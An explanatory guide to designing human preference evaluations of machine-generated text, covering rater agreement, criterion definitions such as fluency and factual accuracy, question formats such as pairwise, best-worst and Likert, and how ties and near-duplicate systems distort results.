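# Designing human preference evaluations of generated text

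## What a human preference evaluation is

A human preference evaluation is a study in which people read several texts that different systems wrote from the same input and judge which is best. The input may be a news article to summarize, a sentence to translate or a question to a chatbot. People may judge each text as a whole or one quality at a time, such as whether it says what matters, gets the facts right or reads well. Developers run these studies to choose between systems and to check whether a change improved one. Researchers also use the judgements to test automatic scoring methods. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found such studies in 43% of papers on natural language generation (NLG) in 2025, slightly fewer than the 46% that used a language model as the judge.

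An intrinsic evaluation judges the text itself. An extrinsic evaluation judges the text's effect on its users, such as whether a summary helps a doctor reach a decision. Extrinsic evaluations cost more and are rare. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) found them in only 3% of the papers it surveyed from two 2018 conferences.

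### One study from start to finish

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, tested whether a new method of choosing among machine-written summaries gave people better ones. A model writes many candidate summaries of one article, and the method scores each candidate and keeps the highest-scoring one. Part of the score measures consensus, which is how far the candidate agrees with the model's other summaries. The rest comes from an automatic checker that assesses whether the article supports the candidate. Automatic measures had already favoured the method, and the human study was meant to confirm that result.

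The team drew 50 articles at random from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories with short human-written summaries. Each article is a *source text*, the document from which a system produces its text. The team assembled five summaries, or *outputs*, for each article. One was the human-written summary, known as the reference, which the study treated as another system's output. The other four came from BART, a 2020 summarization model. The team selected one of these by consensus alone and two by consensus combined with a checker, FENICE for one and FIZZ for the other. The fourth was a baseline, the model's ordinary output with no selection. A source text and its outputs make one *item*, so the study had 50 items.

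The paper prints an example from the same collection, a CNN story about a four-month-old boy buried by the Nepal earthquake. According to the article, the boy lay under the rubble for 22 hours. His father called the army, and the soldiers dug until midnight, gave up, came back in the morning and lifted him out. In the baseline summary, the army searches for 22 hours and then gives up. In the consensus-only and FIZZ versions, the father searches for 22 hours before he calls the army. In the FENICE version, the soldiers search all night. All four convey the main story but get the search wrong. The consensus-only version also has "Nepal's house" collapsing. To notice such errors, a person judging the item has to go back to the article five times.

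The people who did so are the *raters*. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each item. Only workers with at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 90% or more could take part. They first rated each summary from 1 to 5 on three *criteria*, or named qualities: informativeness (does it include the key points?), factuality (does it agree with the article?) and fluency. This produced 2,250 ratings. The workers then ranked the five summaries from best to worst. This ranking was not based on any one criterion, so it shows an *overall preference*. Two summaries could share a rank, which is called a *tie*.

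This is close to ordinary practice. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers and found a median of three raters and 170 judged samples. Of these papers, 22% used Likert scales, as Soetedjo and colleagues did, and only 3% used ranking.

The average ratings were these:

| Summaries | Informativeness | Factuality | Fluency | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
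| Consensus with FENICE | 4.30 | 4.87 | 4.73 | 4.63 |
| Consensus only | 4.31 | 4.74 | 4.66 | 4.57 |
| Baseline | 4.19 | 4.79 | 4.71 | 4.56 |
| Consensus with FIZZ | 3.99 | 4.77 | 4.67 | 4.48 |
| Human reference | 3.32 | 4.57 | 3.87 | 3.92 |

The human reference scored lowest on every measure, and the workers also ranked it worst, so that result is hard to doubt. The order of the machine summaries is less certain. The FENICE version had the highest mean and shared the best average ranks with the consensus-only version, but its mean is only 0.07 above the baseline's, and Soetedjo and colleagues give no confidence interval for the ratings. On factuality, which the method was meant to improve, two of the three new versions scored slightly below the baseline. The last column also needs careful interpretation because the researchers weighted the qualities equally in that average, whereas in the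 ranking each rater decided what mattered most.

### Agreement, ties and levels

*Inter-rater agreement* is a measure of how often raters give the same judgement on the same item. For rankings, a common choice is Kendall's tau. Five summaries form ten pairs, and two raters either put a pair in the same order or in opposite orders. Without ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / 10

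so identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Three raters give three values of tau for each article. Soetedjo and colleagues kept the largest of the three, averaged it over the 50 articles and arrived at 0.703, which they call strong agreement.

Keeping only the largest value inflates the figure because it ignores a rater who disagrees with the other two. If two workers agree perfectly and the third reverses their order, the three values are 1, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.33, but this method records a 1. Even workers who ranked at random would average between 0.3 and 0.4 by this method. The 0.703 is well above that, so the workers were not guessing, but it describes only the two most like-minded raters of each article. Low agreement does not always mean careless work. Van der Lee and colleagues point out that it can reflect real differences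 between readers, which are informative when the aim is to find problems in a text but make it risky to extend the result to readers in general.

A ranking also contains pairwise comparisons, which can be used to compute a system's *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Readers need to know how ties were counted to interpret a win rate. If system A beats system B in 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20, its win rate is 45% if ties count as comparisons but not as wins, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and about 56% if ties are excluded.

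- Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties. A's win rate is then 45 out of 80, or 56%.
- *CoArena* (2026), on comparing AI agents that operate computers, counts a tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 55%.
- *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by automatic scores and not by human choice, counts a tie as a win for neither. A gets 45%, below half, although it won more often than it lost.

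Lee found that ties are most frequent when two systems are close, so the choice matters most in those comparisons. A tie can also mean either that both texts are good or that both are bad. *CoArena* therefore keeps a separate label for "both unacceptable", though its ratings treat that verdict as a tie. Comparisons show only relative quality, as Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) observe in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, so the better of two bad summaries still wins, and the win rate doesn't reveal that both were bad.

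Every number in the table above is an average over 50 articles, and so it supports a conclusion at the *system level*, about which system tends to write the better summary. A conclusion at the *item level* concerns a single source text, for instance which summary of the earthquake story is best. A system can lead on average and still lose on many articles. The evidence differs in strength too: 150 ratings stand behind each system's average on a criterion, but only three behind any one summary. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, put the distinction as arithmetic. Let z_ij be the human score of system i on source text j. A system-level analysis first averages z_ij over all the source texts and then compares the systems. An item-level analysis compares the scores of the different systems within one source text j. (Their own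 name for this is "input level".)

### Why ask people at all

The human reference's last place is a problem for a cheaper alternative to human studies, counting the words that an output shares with a reference text. ROUGE, the best-known of these overlap scores, appeared in 79% of the recent summarization papers surveyed for *References Matter* (2025). Using it assumes that a good summary resembles the reference, but most documents have many good summaries, and people summarize the same document quite differently. *References Matter* scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same document, and they earned only about 25 to 29 points out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a variant that rewards shared words in the same order. Exchanging one plausible reference for another often changed the ranking of the systems. Rankings were more stable with some scores that allow for synonyms or compare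 meaning, but none of the scores tested correlated more than weakly with human ratings on individual summaries.

The problem extends beyond the CNN/DailyMail references. For the same paper, three Master's students chose the best of nine summaries, five by people and four by language models, for each of 48 documents from many genres. A given human summary won about 9% of the time, while the one by Claude 3.5, the most successful model, won 17%. A score that rewards similarity to the human text would therefore push systems away from what these readers chose. Overlap scores are also hard to interpret, because a low score may reflect a factual error or just a correct statement in unexpected words, as van der Lee and colleagues note.

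### Three purposes, three designs

A study of which system readers like needs an overall preference from the people who will use the texts, on the sort of input they bring. Public "arenas" for chatbots work this way. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes the procedure: a user talks to two anonymous models and picks the better response or declares a draw, and the site then moves rating points from the loser to the winner. The site does not tell users what "better" means, nor should it for this purpose. Experts are poor substitutes for these users because their judgements predict those of ordinary readers only to a limited extent, according to evidence that van der Lee and colleagues review.

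Asking which system is better on a stated criterion is a different task. The designer has to define the criterion, and the raters have to be able to apply it. To judge factual accuracy, for example, they need the source text and the patience to check it. General preference is not a substitute for a rating on the criterion. In the study by Soetedjo and colleagues, the consensus-only summaries were among the two best ranked, yet they had the lowest factuality rating of the four machine versions. The gap is too small to prove anything about those systems, but it shows how general preference and factuality ratings can differ. The choice of inputs changes as well. Lee recommends varied, open-ended inputs when the goal is realism, and a curated or task-focused set when the goal is to rank systems on a limited budget.

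The third purpose is to find out whether an automatic score can be trusted, which researchers call meta-evaluation. The score is compared with human judgements, and the systems matter only as sources of outputs. Such a study needs outputs of varied quality and, for any claim at the system level, a good number of systems. The six datasets that Gao and colleagues assembled have between 5 and 16 systems each. *References Matter* had only four models for its multi-genre documents, so it left them out of the system-level analysis. The 50-article study, with five competitors, was adequate for comparing summaries but would provide only weak evidence for validating a score. The designer should also choose the level of analysis and the correlation statistic in advance, because on one widely used summarization dataset, Gao and colleagues found that any two of their twelve ways of computing the correlation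 ranked the automatic scores differently.

### The decisions in order

Mei and colleagues advise researchers to fit the design to the needs of the study and to write down the reasons for each choice. The order of the choices matters because a later choice rarely fixes a problem with an earlier one. For example, adding raters makes an average more precise but doesn't clarify a vague criterion.

1. Settle the purpose, and whether the conclusion is to hold for systems or for single outputs.
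2. Choose the source texts and the systems. They limit how far the result will generalize.
3. Name the criteria, if there are any, and define them in words that a rater can apply.
4. Choose the form of the question: a pair, the best of several, a full ranking or a rating. Decide at the same time whether raters give one overall choice, a judgement on each criterion, or both.
5. Work out how raters will check factual accuracy and coverage. Both require work with the source text or some other evidence, and an impression from one reading is seldom enough.
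6. Find the raters. What they must know follows from the purpose and from the checking they have to do; how to screen and train them comes next.
7. Run a small pilot, then fix the number of items, the number of raters per item, the treatment of ties and the rule for declaring a winner, all before the main collection starts.
8. Report the instructions, the raters, the agreement between them and the uncertainty of the result in enough detail for someone else to repeat the study.

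## Defining relevance, fluency, factual accuracy and coverage

Raters given only the word "fluency" interpret it differently, and so do researchers. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviews 165 papers with human evaluations, published at two text-generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion, and used 204 different names for those criteria. Grouping the evaluations by what the raters had judged reduced the 204 names to 71 distinct criteria.

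"Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, among them grammaticality, readability, humanlikeness and several mixtures of these. Conversely, papers that reported "accuracy", "correctness", "informativeness" and "clarity" had all tested whether the content was right given the input. The exact counts are uncertain because the team often had to infer the criterion. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 didn't define it and 311 didn't give the question that raters answered. In the team's last test of agreement, before a final revision of the guidelines, their choices of criterion scored at most 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the general finding doesn't depend on the exact counts. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found the same problem in another field, where nearly half of the criteria called "fluency" were grammaticality or naturalness. The problem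 also affects surveys that count criteria. The guidelines that Yang and colleagues wrote for their survey call for each paper's exact terminology, so their count for "fluency" includes every use of that name, whatever was measured.

When a criterion's name, its definition and the question put to raters disagree, the question determines what is measured, because it is what raters answer. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) gives the example of a 2018 study by Novikova and colleagues, which reported "naturalness" but asked raters whether a native speaker could have produced the utterance. A native speaker could easily have produced "Is your bank account overdrawn", but it would not be natural in the middle of cooking instructions.

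### The QCET taxonomy

QCET stands for Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy. Belz and colleagues started from the 71 criteria of the 2020 survey, added two surveys of 60 papers each from 2022 to 2024, and arrived at 111. They had built an interactive tool for browsing such taxonomies in 2024, and QCET runs in it. The taxonomy records the criteria that researchers use and does not prescribe any. To place a criterion in it, a designer settles three things:

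1. The frame of reference, meaning what the rater has to compare the output with. It may be nothing beyond the output itself, the input, a set of target outputs such as human references, or something outside the system, such as a web search or a user with a task to finish.
2. The type of quality. A "correctness" criterion rests on countable errors, so an output with none is perfect. A "goodness" criterion has no such end point, since even a fluent text could be more fluent. A "feature", such as length, may be better high or low depending on the purpose.
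3. The aspect judged: the form of the output, its content, or the two together.

The four criteria fall into place as follows. Factual accuracy takes two rows because its frame of reference can differ.

| Criterion | Nearest name in QCET | Compared with | Type | Aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Fluency | nothing else | goodness | form and content together |
| Relevance | Relevance to Input | the input | goodness | content |
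| Faithfulness | Consistency with Input | the input | correctness | content |
| Factual accuracy against the world | Factual Truth | outside evidence | correctness | content |
| Coverage | Coverage of Topics | the input | correctness | content |

The third column determines what goes on the rater's screen. The taxonomy is less helpful for wording definitions. Its definition of fluency is that a better system produces more fluent outputs. This circularity is deliberate, because Belz and colleagues avoid defining one criterion by the name of another. The definition works for sorting papers but doesn't explain fluency to a rater. The explanatory notes and model questions are more useful, because raters can learn from them whether to judge the form only, the meaning only or both, and to ignore the rest.

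### Fluency

Published definitions of fluency differ in how much text they apply to. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021), a widely used collection of rated news summaries, defined it as "the quality of individual sentences". Raters were to look for formatting problems, capitalization errors and ungrammatical sentences that make the text hard to read. A separate criterion, coherence, covered how the sentences connect. Howcroft and colleagues define a fluent text as one that flows well and is not, for example, a sequence of unconnected parts. A summary of five correct sentences that jump from topic to topic therefore gets full marks for fluency under the first definition but poor marks under the second.

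Definitions of fluency also differ in which faults they count. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) limits fluency to grammar, word choice and spelling. *LingGen* (2024) adds logical flow, which depends partly on content, and *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) adds structure and coherence.

A detailed description of each score can settle such questions. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) had native speakers score texts from 1 to 5, with a description for each score. A 5 reads like the work of a proficient native speaker, a 4 is grammatically correct but slightly awkward, and a 3 is clear but has some grammatical errors. On this scale, a naturally phrased text with a few grammatical errors scores below a slightly awkward one with none. Designers who care more about natural phrasing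 would need to rewrite the descriptions of 3 and 4. The scale also gives a 1 to error messages and texts in the wrong language, which are easy to forget when writing a scale.

### Relevance and coverage

*SummEval* defines relevance as the "selection of important content from the source". The summary should include only important information, and Fabbri and colleagues told raters to penalize redundancies and excess. They do not mention a penalty for omitting important content, but a rater could easily read the definition as including one, which would make relevance overlap with coverage.

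A small calculation shows how the two differ. Suppose an article makes ten points, four of them important. One summary gives three points, all important. Another gives eight, including all four important ones.

- Share of the summary that is important: 3 of 3 for the short summary, 4 of 8 for the long one.
- Share of the important points that the summary contains: 3 of 4 for the short one, 4 of 4 for the long one.

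The short summary does better on relevance in the strict sense, and the long one does better on coverage. A rater who has only the phrase "selection of important content" may use either fraction or a blend of the two. Other collections have split the criterion. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) reports that FFCI has separate ratings for focus and coverage, and that SEAHORSE has separate ratings for main ideas and conciseness.

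QCET has the same overlap. In an example about a booking site that wants short highlights of each property, Belz and colleagues split "covers the main selling points" into three requirements: the highlights should include all the most important points, leave out what isn't a selling point (such as being a long way from the city centre), and express the points clearly. They suggest the criterion Relevance to Input for the first requirement, which would ordinarily be called coverage. Their Coverage of Topics criterion assumes that the input already provides a set of topics to check.

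Raters can judge relevance to a request without ranking content by importance. In one study that Belz and colleagues cite, raters judged on a three-point scale whether a counselling system's reply was on topic and relevant to the conversation so far. If someone asks a chatbot when the library reopens, the date alone is a fully relevant answer, but it would be a poor summary of the library's notice. Instructions must therefore specify what the text should be relevant to.

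*Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) assesses coverage with a question about how much of a reference text's meaning the output includes, and adds the note "This is not a question of fluency." This wording suits the paper's task because the output should carry the whole meaning of a sentence. Summaries have to leave things out, so for them the question must be limited to the important content, which someone has to identify in advance, for instance by listing content units.

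### Factual accuracy

*SummEval* calls factual accuracy "consistency" and judges it against the source article. A consistent summary contains only statements that the article entails, and raters also penalize invented facts. Omissions do not count as errors. But Dai and colleagues quote another wording from the same project, which asks raters to consider whether the summary reproduces "all facts accurately", and a reader could take that to mean that a missing fact is an error. Dai and colleagues contrast this wording with a 2022 definition by Honovich and colleagues, which requires only that any factual information in the text agree with the source and exempts personal and social statements.

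*Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020), a paper on turning structured data into sentences, uses a broad definition of "accurate". Crowd workers compared each output with a human-written text and marked it "accurate" only if it conveyed all the factual information, with nothing added or repeated. This one label covered faithfulness, coverage and redundancy. A text with no false statements would therefore fail if it left out a fact, and readers of the results could not tell that failure from one caused by added or repeated information.

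Instructions for rating factual accuracy have to state whether raters should compare the text with its source or with real-world facts, and which departures count as errors. If a summary adds that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the article never mentions it, the addition is true but unsupported by the source. If the article contains a wrong figure, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the source but factually wrong.

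### When one criterion affects another

Separate definitions do not guarantee separate judgements. For *SummEval*, five crowd workers and three experts rated summaries of 100 articles by 16 models on four criteria. The pattern of disagreement among the crowd workers looked much alike on all four, which Fabbri and colleagues suggest may mean that an overall impression coloured every score. Three summaries of one story, about a palace guard who slips on a manhole cover, make the point clearer:

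| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and correct | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Factual errors, unclear pronouns | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Correct, but with repeated words | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The last summary contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts marked this down under fluency, while the crowd workers also lowered the summary's consistency score, although its facts were right. These examples are hand-picked, and the experts had the advantage of a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores. This raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71. In the first round they had agreed less than the crowd workers, who scored 0.49, so expertise alone did not produce a shared reading of the definitions.

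Errors in content can also affect fluency ratings. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, crowd workers rated fluency on a seven-point scale, with high fluency defined as grammatical, natural text that a skilled native speaker could have written. On one dataset the new system averaged 5.23 and the older one 4.54, a wider gap than the researchers expected from the automatic scores. They conjectured that workers had treated errors of meaning as breaks in fluency, citing the phrase "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which is grammatical but gives a politician's name as a length. The conjecture is plausible but untested, and the older system also left placeholders such as "PATIENT-1" in its sentences, which would lower its fluency scores too. The definition of fluency also contributed to the problem, since a skilled native speaker would be unlikely to write the runway phrase.

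A high correlation between two criteria suggests that raters find them hard to tell apart, as Van der Lee and colleagues note, but the qualities themselves may also be related. Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020), in *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, studied systems that write a sentence from a graph of its meaning. Raters first scored fluency with only the outputs in view, then saw the graph and scored adequacy, or how accurately the sentence expressed that meaning. The correlation between the two scores was 0.68 in the pilot and 0.58 in the main study. The main study had clearer instructions but also better outputs, so either could explain the drop. Part of the correlation was unavoidable, because a sentence that nobody understands cannot score well on meaning, and both raters marked 50 of the 116 least fluent outputs as impossible to understand. Still, a single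 score would have hidden a difference between the two middle-ranked systems, one of which led on fluency by 67 points to 62 while the other led on adequacy by 69 to 64.

### Three summaries under two sets of instructions

Take this invented notice as the source text:

The Harbour Street library will close on 3 March for roof repairs and reopen on 14 April. In the meantime, readers can return books and collect reservations at the town hall. The library will charge no fines for books due during the closure.

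Three systems summarize it:

- A: "Harbour Street library will close for roof repairs on 13 March and reopen on 14 April. Meanwhile, readers can return books and collect reservations at the town hall, and they will pay no fines."
- B: "Harbour Street library will close on 3 March for roof repairs."
- C: "The Harbour Street library closing is on 3 March because of repairing the roof, and reopening 14 April. For return of books and collecting of reservations is town hall. Fines for books due in the closure are none."

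The loose instructions are one line long: score each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance, fluency, accuracy and coverage. A reasonable rater might treat A's wrong date as a one-digit typo, lower B's scores for both relevance and coverage because of its omissions, and lower all four of C's scores because its English is awkward.

The tight instructions define each criterion for people who use the library:

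- Relevance: does everything in the summary matter to a library user? Ignore omissions, errors and style.
- Fluency: does it read like the work of a skilled writer? Ignore whether it is true or complete. Give 2 if most sentences need correction but the meaning is clear.
- Factual accuracy: compare every statement with the notice and ignore omissions. Give 5 for no errors, 3 for an error that would not change what a reader does, and 1 for an error that would.
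- Coverage: count how many of six points the summary gives correctly (closing date, reopening date, reason, returns, reservations, fines). Give 5 for six points, 4 for five, 3 for four, 2 for three and 1 for fewer.

| Instructions | Summary | Relevance | Fluency | Factual accuracy | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Loose | B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
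| Loose | C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Tight | A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Tight | B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Tight | C | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17 |

The order reverses from A, B, C to C, B, A, although the summaries haven't changed. A's wrong date now counts heavily against it, because a reader who trusts the date may go to the library when it is closed.

The tight version reflects a judgement that a misleading date is worse than bad English, and a publisher choosing a system whose output a human editor will correct might disagree. The date also lowers A's score twice, under accuracy and under coverage. If a wrong date still counted as covered, A would tie with B. The totals also weight the four criteria equally, and B would win if fluency counted double. Tight definitions still involve such choices, but they let readers see and dispute them.

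### Writing and piloting the instructions

Each question should ask about one quality and state what to ignore. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that mixed two to four criteria, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. Answers to such questions vary more because raters weigh the criteria differently. When an error could count against two criteria, as a wrong date could for coverage and accuracy, the instructions should tell raters under which one to record it. Having raters score fluency before they see the source, as Manning and colleagues did, prevents them from lowering the score for errors that only the source reveals. They can still lower it for errors they notice without the source.

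Definitions should also cover boundary cases. The meaning graphs in Manning and colleagues' study do not record tense, and the team expected raters, all trained in the notation, to accept any tense. The researchers learned afterwards that at least one rater had sometimes marked a tense other than the present as added information. Agreement on the checkbox for added information averaged only 0.35 after correction for chance. One sentence in the instructions would have settled how to treat tense. The guidelines for *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* do cover such cases. The data for one locomotive give its length as 17068.8 with no unit, and under the guidelines an output that adds "meters" contains one piece of invented information.

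Examples show raters what each score means. Manning and colleagues took theirs from the pilot, choosing outputs that all raters had scored very high or very low, or had marked with the same error. Someone other than the writer should check each example against the description beside it. In *LingGen*, a fluency score of 4 means slightly awkward phrasing but no grammatical errors, and the example describes a woman taking a walk "for enjoying the weather". Many readers would call that a grammatical error and give it a 3.

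The pilot then tests the instructions. Manning and colleagues had three raters judge 25 sentences and changed the design on the raters' advice. They cut the batches to ten sentences, added examples and replaced "sentence" with "utterance", because some outputs were fragments. Agreement should be calculated separately for each question. In that pilot, it was 0.78 for fluency but 0.28 for added information, the checkbox that later caused trouble.

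A pilot should also include a few outputs like the three library summaries, each good on one criterion and bad on another. If raters give such an output nearly the same score on every criterion, they are not applying the definitions. If two raters' scores are far apart, the designer can ask each rater which words in the definitions led to the score, and rewrite those words. The experts for *SummEval* discussed their disagreements during the actual data collection, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that seeing other people's scores can pull raters towards the average. Discussing scores does no harm in a pilot, provided the main study uses new items and raters score them independently.

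## Choosing the question: pair, best of several, ranking or rating

Even when the criteria are clear, the form of the question can change the result. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human ratings of chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 7, and choices between pairs of the same responses, with an "equal" option. For 500 pairs, the order implied by the ratings matched the direct choice only 40.6% of the time. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, and in the other 45% one gave a tie and the other a winner. Ordinary disagreement between raters explains part of this mismatch. A fourth rater's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when either the rater or the majority, but not both, chose "equal".

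The question format also affected whether one system looked clearly better than another. Bansal and colleagues improved a model in two ways, using ratings as feedback for one version and comparisons for the other. When people compared outputs directly, the comparison-based version raised the model's win rate against a third system by 11.2 points, and the ratings-based version raised it by 5.3. When people rated the outputs, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

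One likely reason is that people do not compare two texts by scoring each and subtracting. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) bases this view on experiments with 100 people each, on tasks such as counting the misspelled words in paragraphs. The errors in direct comparisons differed from those in comparisons calculated from scores.

### What each format yields and costs

Suppose five systems summarize one article. The formats differ in how many of the ten pairs of summaries one rater's answer settles.

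| Format | What the rater does | Pairs settled, five outputs | Pairs settled, k outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-several choice | Picks the best | 4 | k − 1 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst | 7 | 2k − 3 |
| Full ranking | Puts all in order | 10 | k(k − 1)/2 |
| Likert rating | Scores each output | 10, minus equal scores | k(k − 1)/2, minus equal scores |

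*Pairwise comparison* is the easiest task because the rater considers only two texts at a time. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, from 10 pairs for five systems to 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Large studies therefore collect judgments on only some of the pairs and use a statistical model to estimate the overall order.

A *best-of-several choice* also takes one click, and it yields more pairwise preferences. It doesn't rank the texts that weren't chosen, so a system that always comes second looks the same as one that always comes last.

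*Best-worst scaling* adds a second click. With four outputs, the best one beats three others and the worst one loses to two more, which settles five of the six pairs and leaves open only the order of the middle two. A system's score is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

and runs from −1 to 1. A system that raters saw 20 times, picking it as best 9 times and worst 3 times, scores 6/20 = 0.30. A score of 0 is ambiguous, because it can belong to a system that raters never pick either way or to one that they pick as best and worst equally often. The two counts should therefore appear beside the score.

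A *full ranking* gives a preference for every pair of texts, but it requires raters to make distinctions in the middle of the order that they may not care about. Designers can allow ties or have raters stop early, for example after ranking the top three.

Of these formats, only a *Likert rating* shows whether an output is good in itself. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list four weaknesses of such scales. Raters differ in what they mean by a 4, one rater's standard drifts over time, some people favour one part of the scale, and the steps may be too coarse or too fine. When workers rated the same 180 words and phrases a second time for positive or negative feeling, on a nine-point scale, they changed their score in 37% of cases.

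In their main experiment, Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers judge 3,207 words and short phrases both by rating and by best-worst scaling, with the same number of answers for each. They then measured *split-half reliability* by randomly dividing the answers into two halves, computing scores from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% of the answers. Needing fewer answers saves less work with longer texts, because each best-worst answer covered four terms, and four summaries take much longer to read than one, while four words hardly do.

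Reading often takes up most of the raters' time, and the amount of reading depends on which text is long. With an 800-word article and five 60-word summaries, one rater who sees all five together reads 1,100 words. Ten raters who take one pair each read 9,200 words in total, mostly because each of them has to read the article. Five research reports of 3,000 words each would take one rater about an hour to read, and the rater may have forgotten the first report by the end of the last. Ten separate pairs would increase the total reading from 15,000 words to 60,000, but nobody would have to remember more than two reports.

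### Vote splitting

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer system B to system A. The developer then adds a lightly modified version of B and asks raters to pick the best of three. The 40 raters who prefer A still pick it, but the other 60 split, with 30 picking B and 30 the modified version. A now has the most picks, although 60 raters prefer both versions of B to A.

Elections have the same problem. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, calls two candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes the result, except that a win may pass from one clone to the other. Counting first choices fails this test. Human evaluations are especially prone to this problem because developers often enter several versions of one method. Soetedjo and colleagues compared three versions of their method with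 one baseline, and a best-of-several choice could have split the method's support three ways. In *References Matter*, students chose among nine summaries, so a small share of the picks could mean that they disliked a summary or that they split their votes between it and a similar one.

Full rankings contain enough information to solve the problem. One method, instant runoff, drops the output with the fewest first places and moves its supporters' votes to their next choices. In the example, B and its near-copy tie for last, and dropping either one leaves the other ahead of A by 60 votes to 40. Real outputs are rarely perfect clones, and Delemazure proved that with four or more candidates, instant runoff and two other clone-proof rules cannot guarantee the same protection against near-copies. However, in data from Scottish elections, skating contests and small deliberating groups, the more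 alike two similar candidates were, the less often removing one of them changed the winner.

The usual way of summarizing rankings, the average rank, has the opposite fault, because a near-copy can help the original. Keep the 60 to 40 preference for B, but now add a slightly worse copy of A:

- 60 raters rank B first, A second and the copy third.
- 40 raters rank A first, the copy second and B third.

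B's average rank is (60 × 1 + 40 × 3)/100 = 1.8, and A's is (60 × 2 + 40 × 1)/100 = 1.6, so A ranks ahead of B. A also has the higher best-worst score, 0.40 to 0.20, because the copy gets the "worst" votes that A would otherwise have received. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) shows the same flaw in the Borda count, which awards points by rank. B still wins the head-to-head count 60 to 40, so a study that collects rankings should report that count for every pair. A study that collects only best picks should include only one version of each method.

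### Averages against majorities

Ratings can also contradict a majority. Three raters score two outputs:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Output B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.7 |

Two of the three raters prefer A, but B has the higher mean because rater 3 scored B four points above A, while the other two each scored A only one point above B. The mean is the better guide if rater 3 noticed that A gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, but the majority preference is better if rater 3 just uses the ends of the scale more freely than the others.

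Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that average ratings represent people's preferences only under assumptions that raters often do not meet. One is that all steps on the scale are equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as moving from 4 to 5. Even with equal steps, rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose a rater values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to give a score. System X produces two texts that the rater values at 2.9 each, and system Y produces one valued at 2.1 and one at 3.1. X is better on average, at 2.9 to 2.6, but its scores are 3 and 3 while Y's are 3 and 4. Rounding up can cause such a reversal only when the true averages are less than a point apart, which is common when a new system improves slightly on an old one.

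Another assumption is that different raters' scores are comparable. If everyone scores every system, a harsh rater lowers all the systems' scores alike, which has little effect on the comparison. But a rater who uses the whole scale has more influence on the averages than one who stays between 3 and 4. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale with an example of the best and the worst possible output, so that all raters use the same end points. They consider this feasible for translation but not for stories, which can be excellent in too many ways.

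They also consider win rates inadequate, because a system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails very badly. They propose asking raters about the systems directly. Each rater reads several outputs from each system, then estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that one system writes better than the other. The rater decides how much rare, severe failures count against many small wins.

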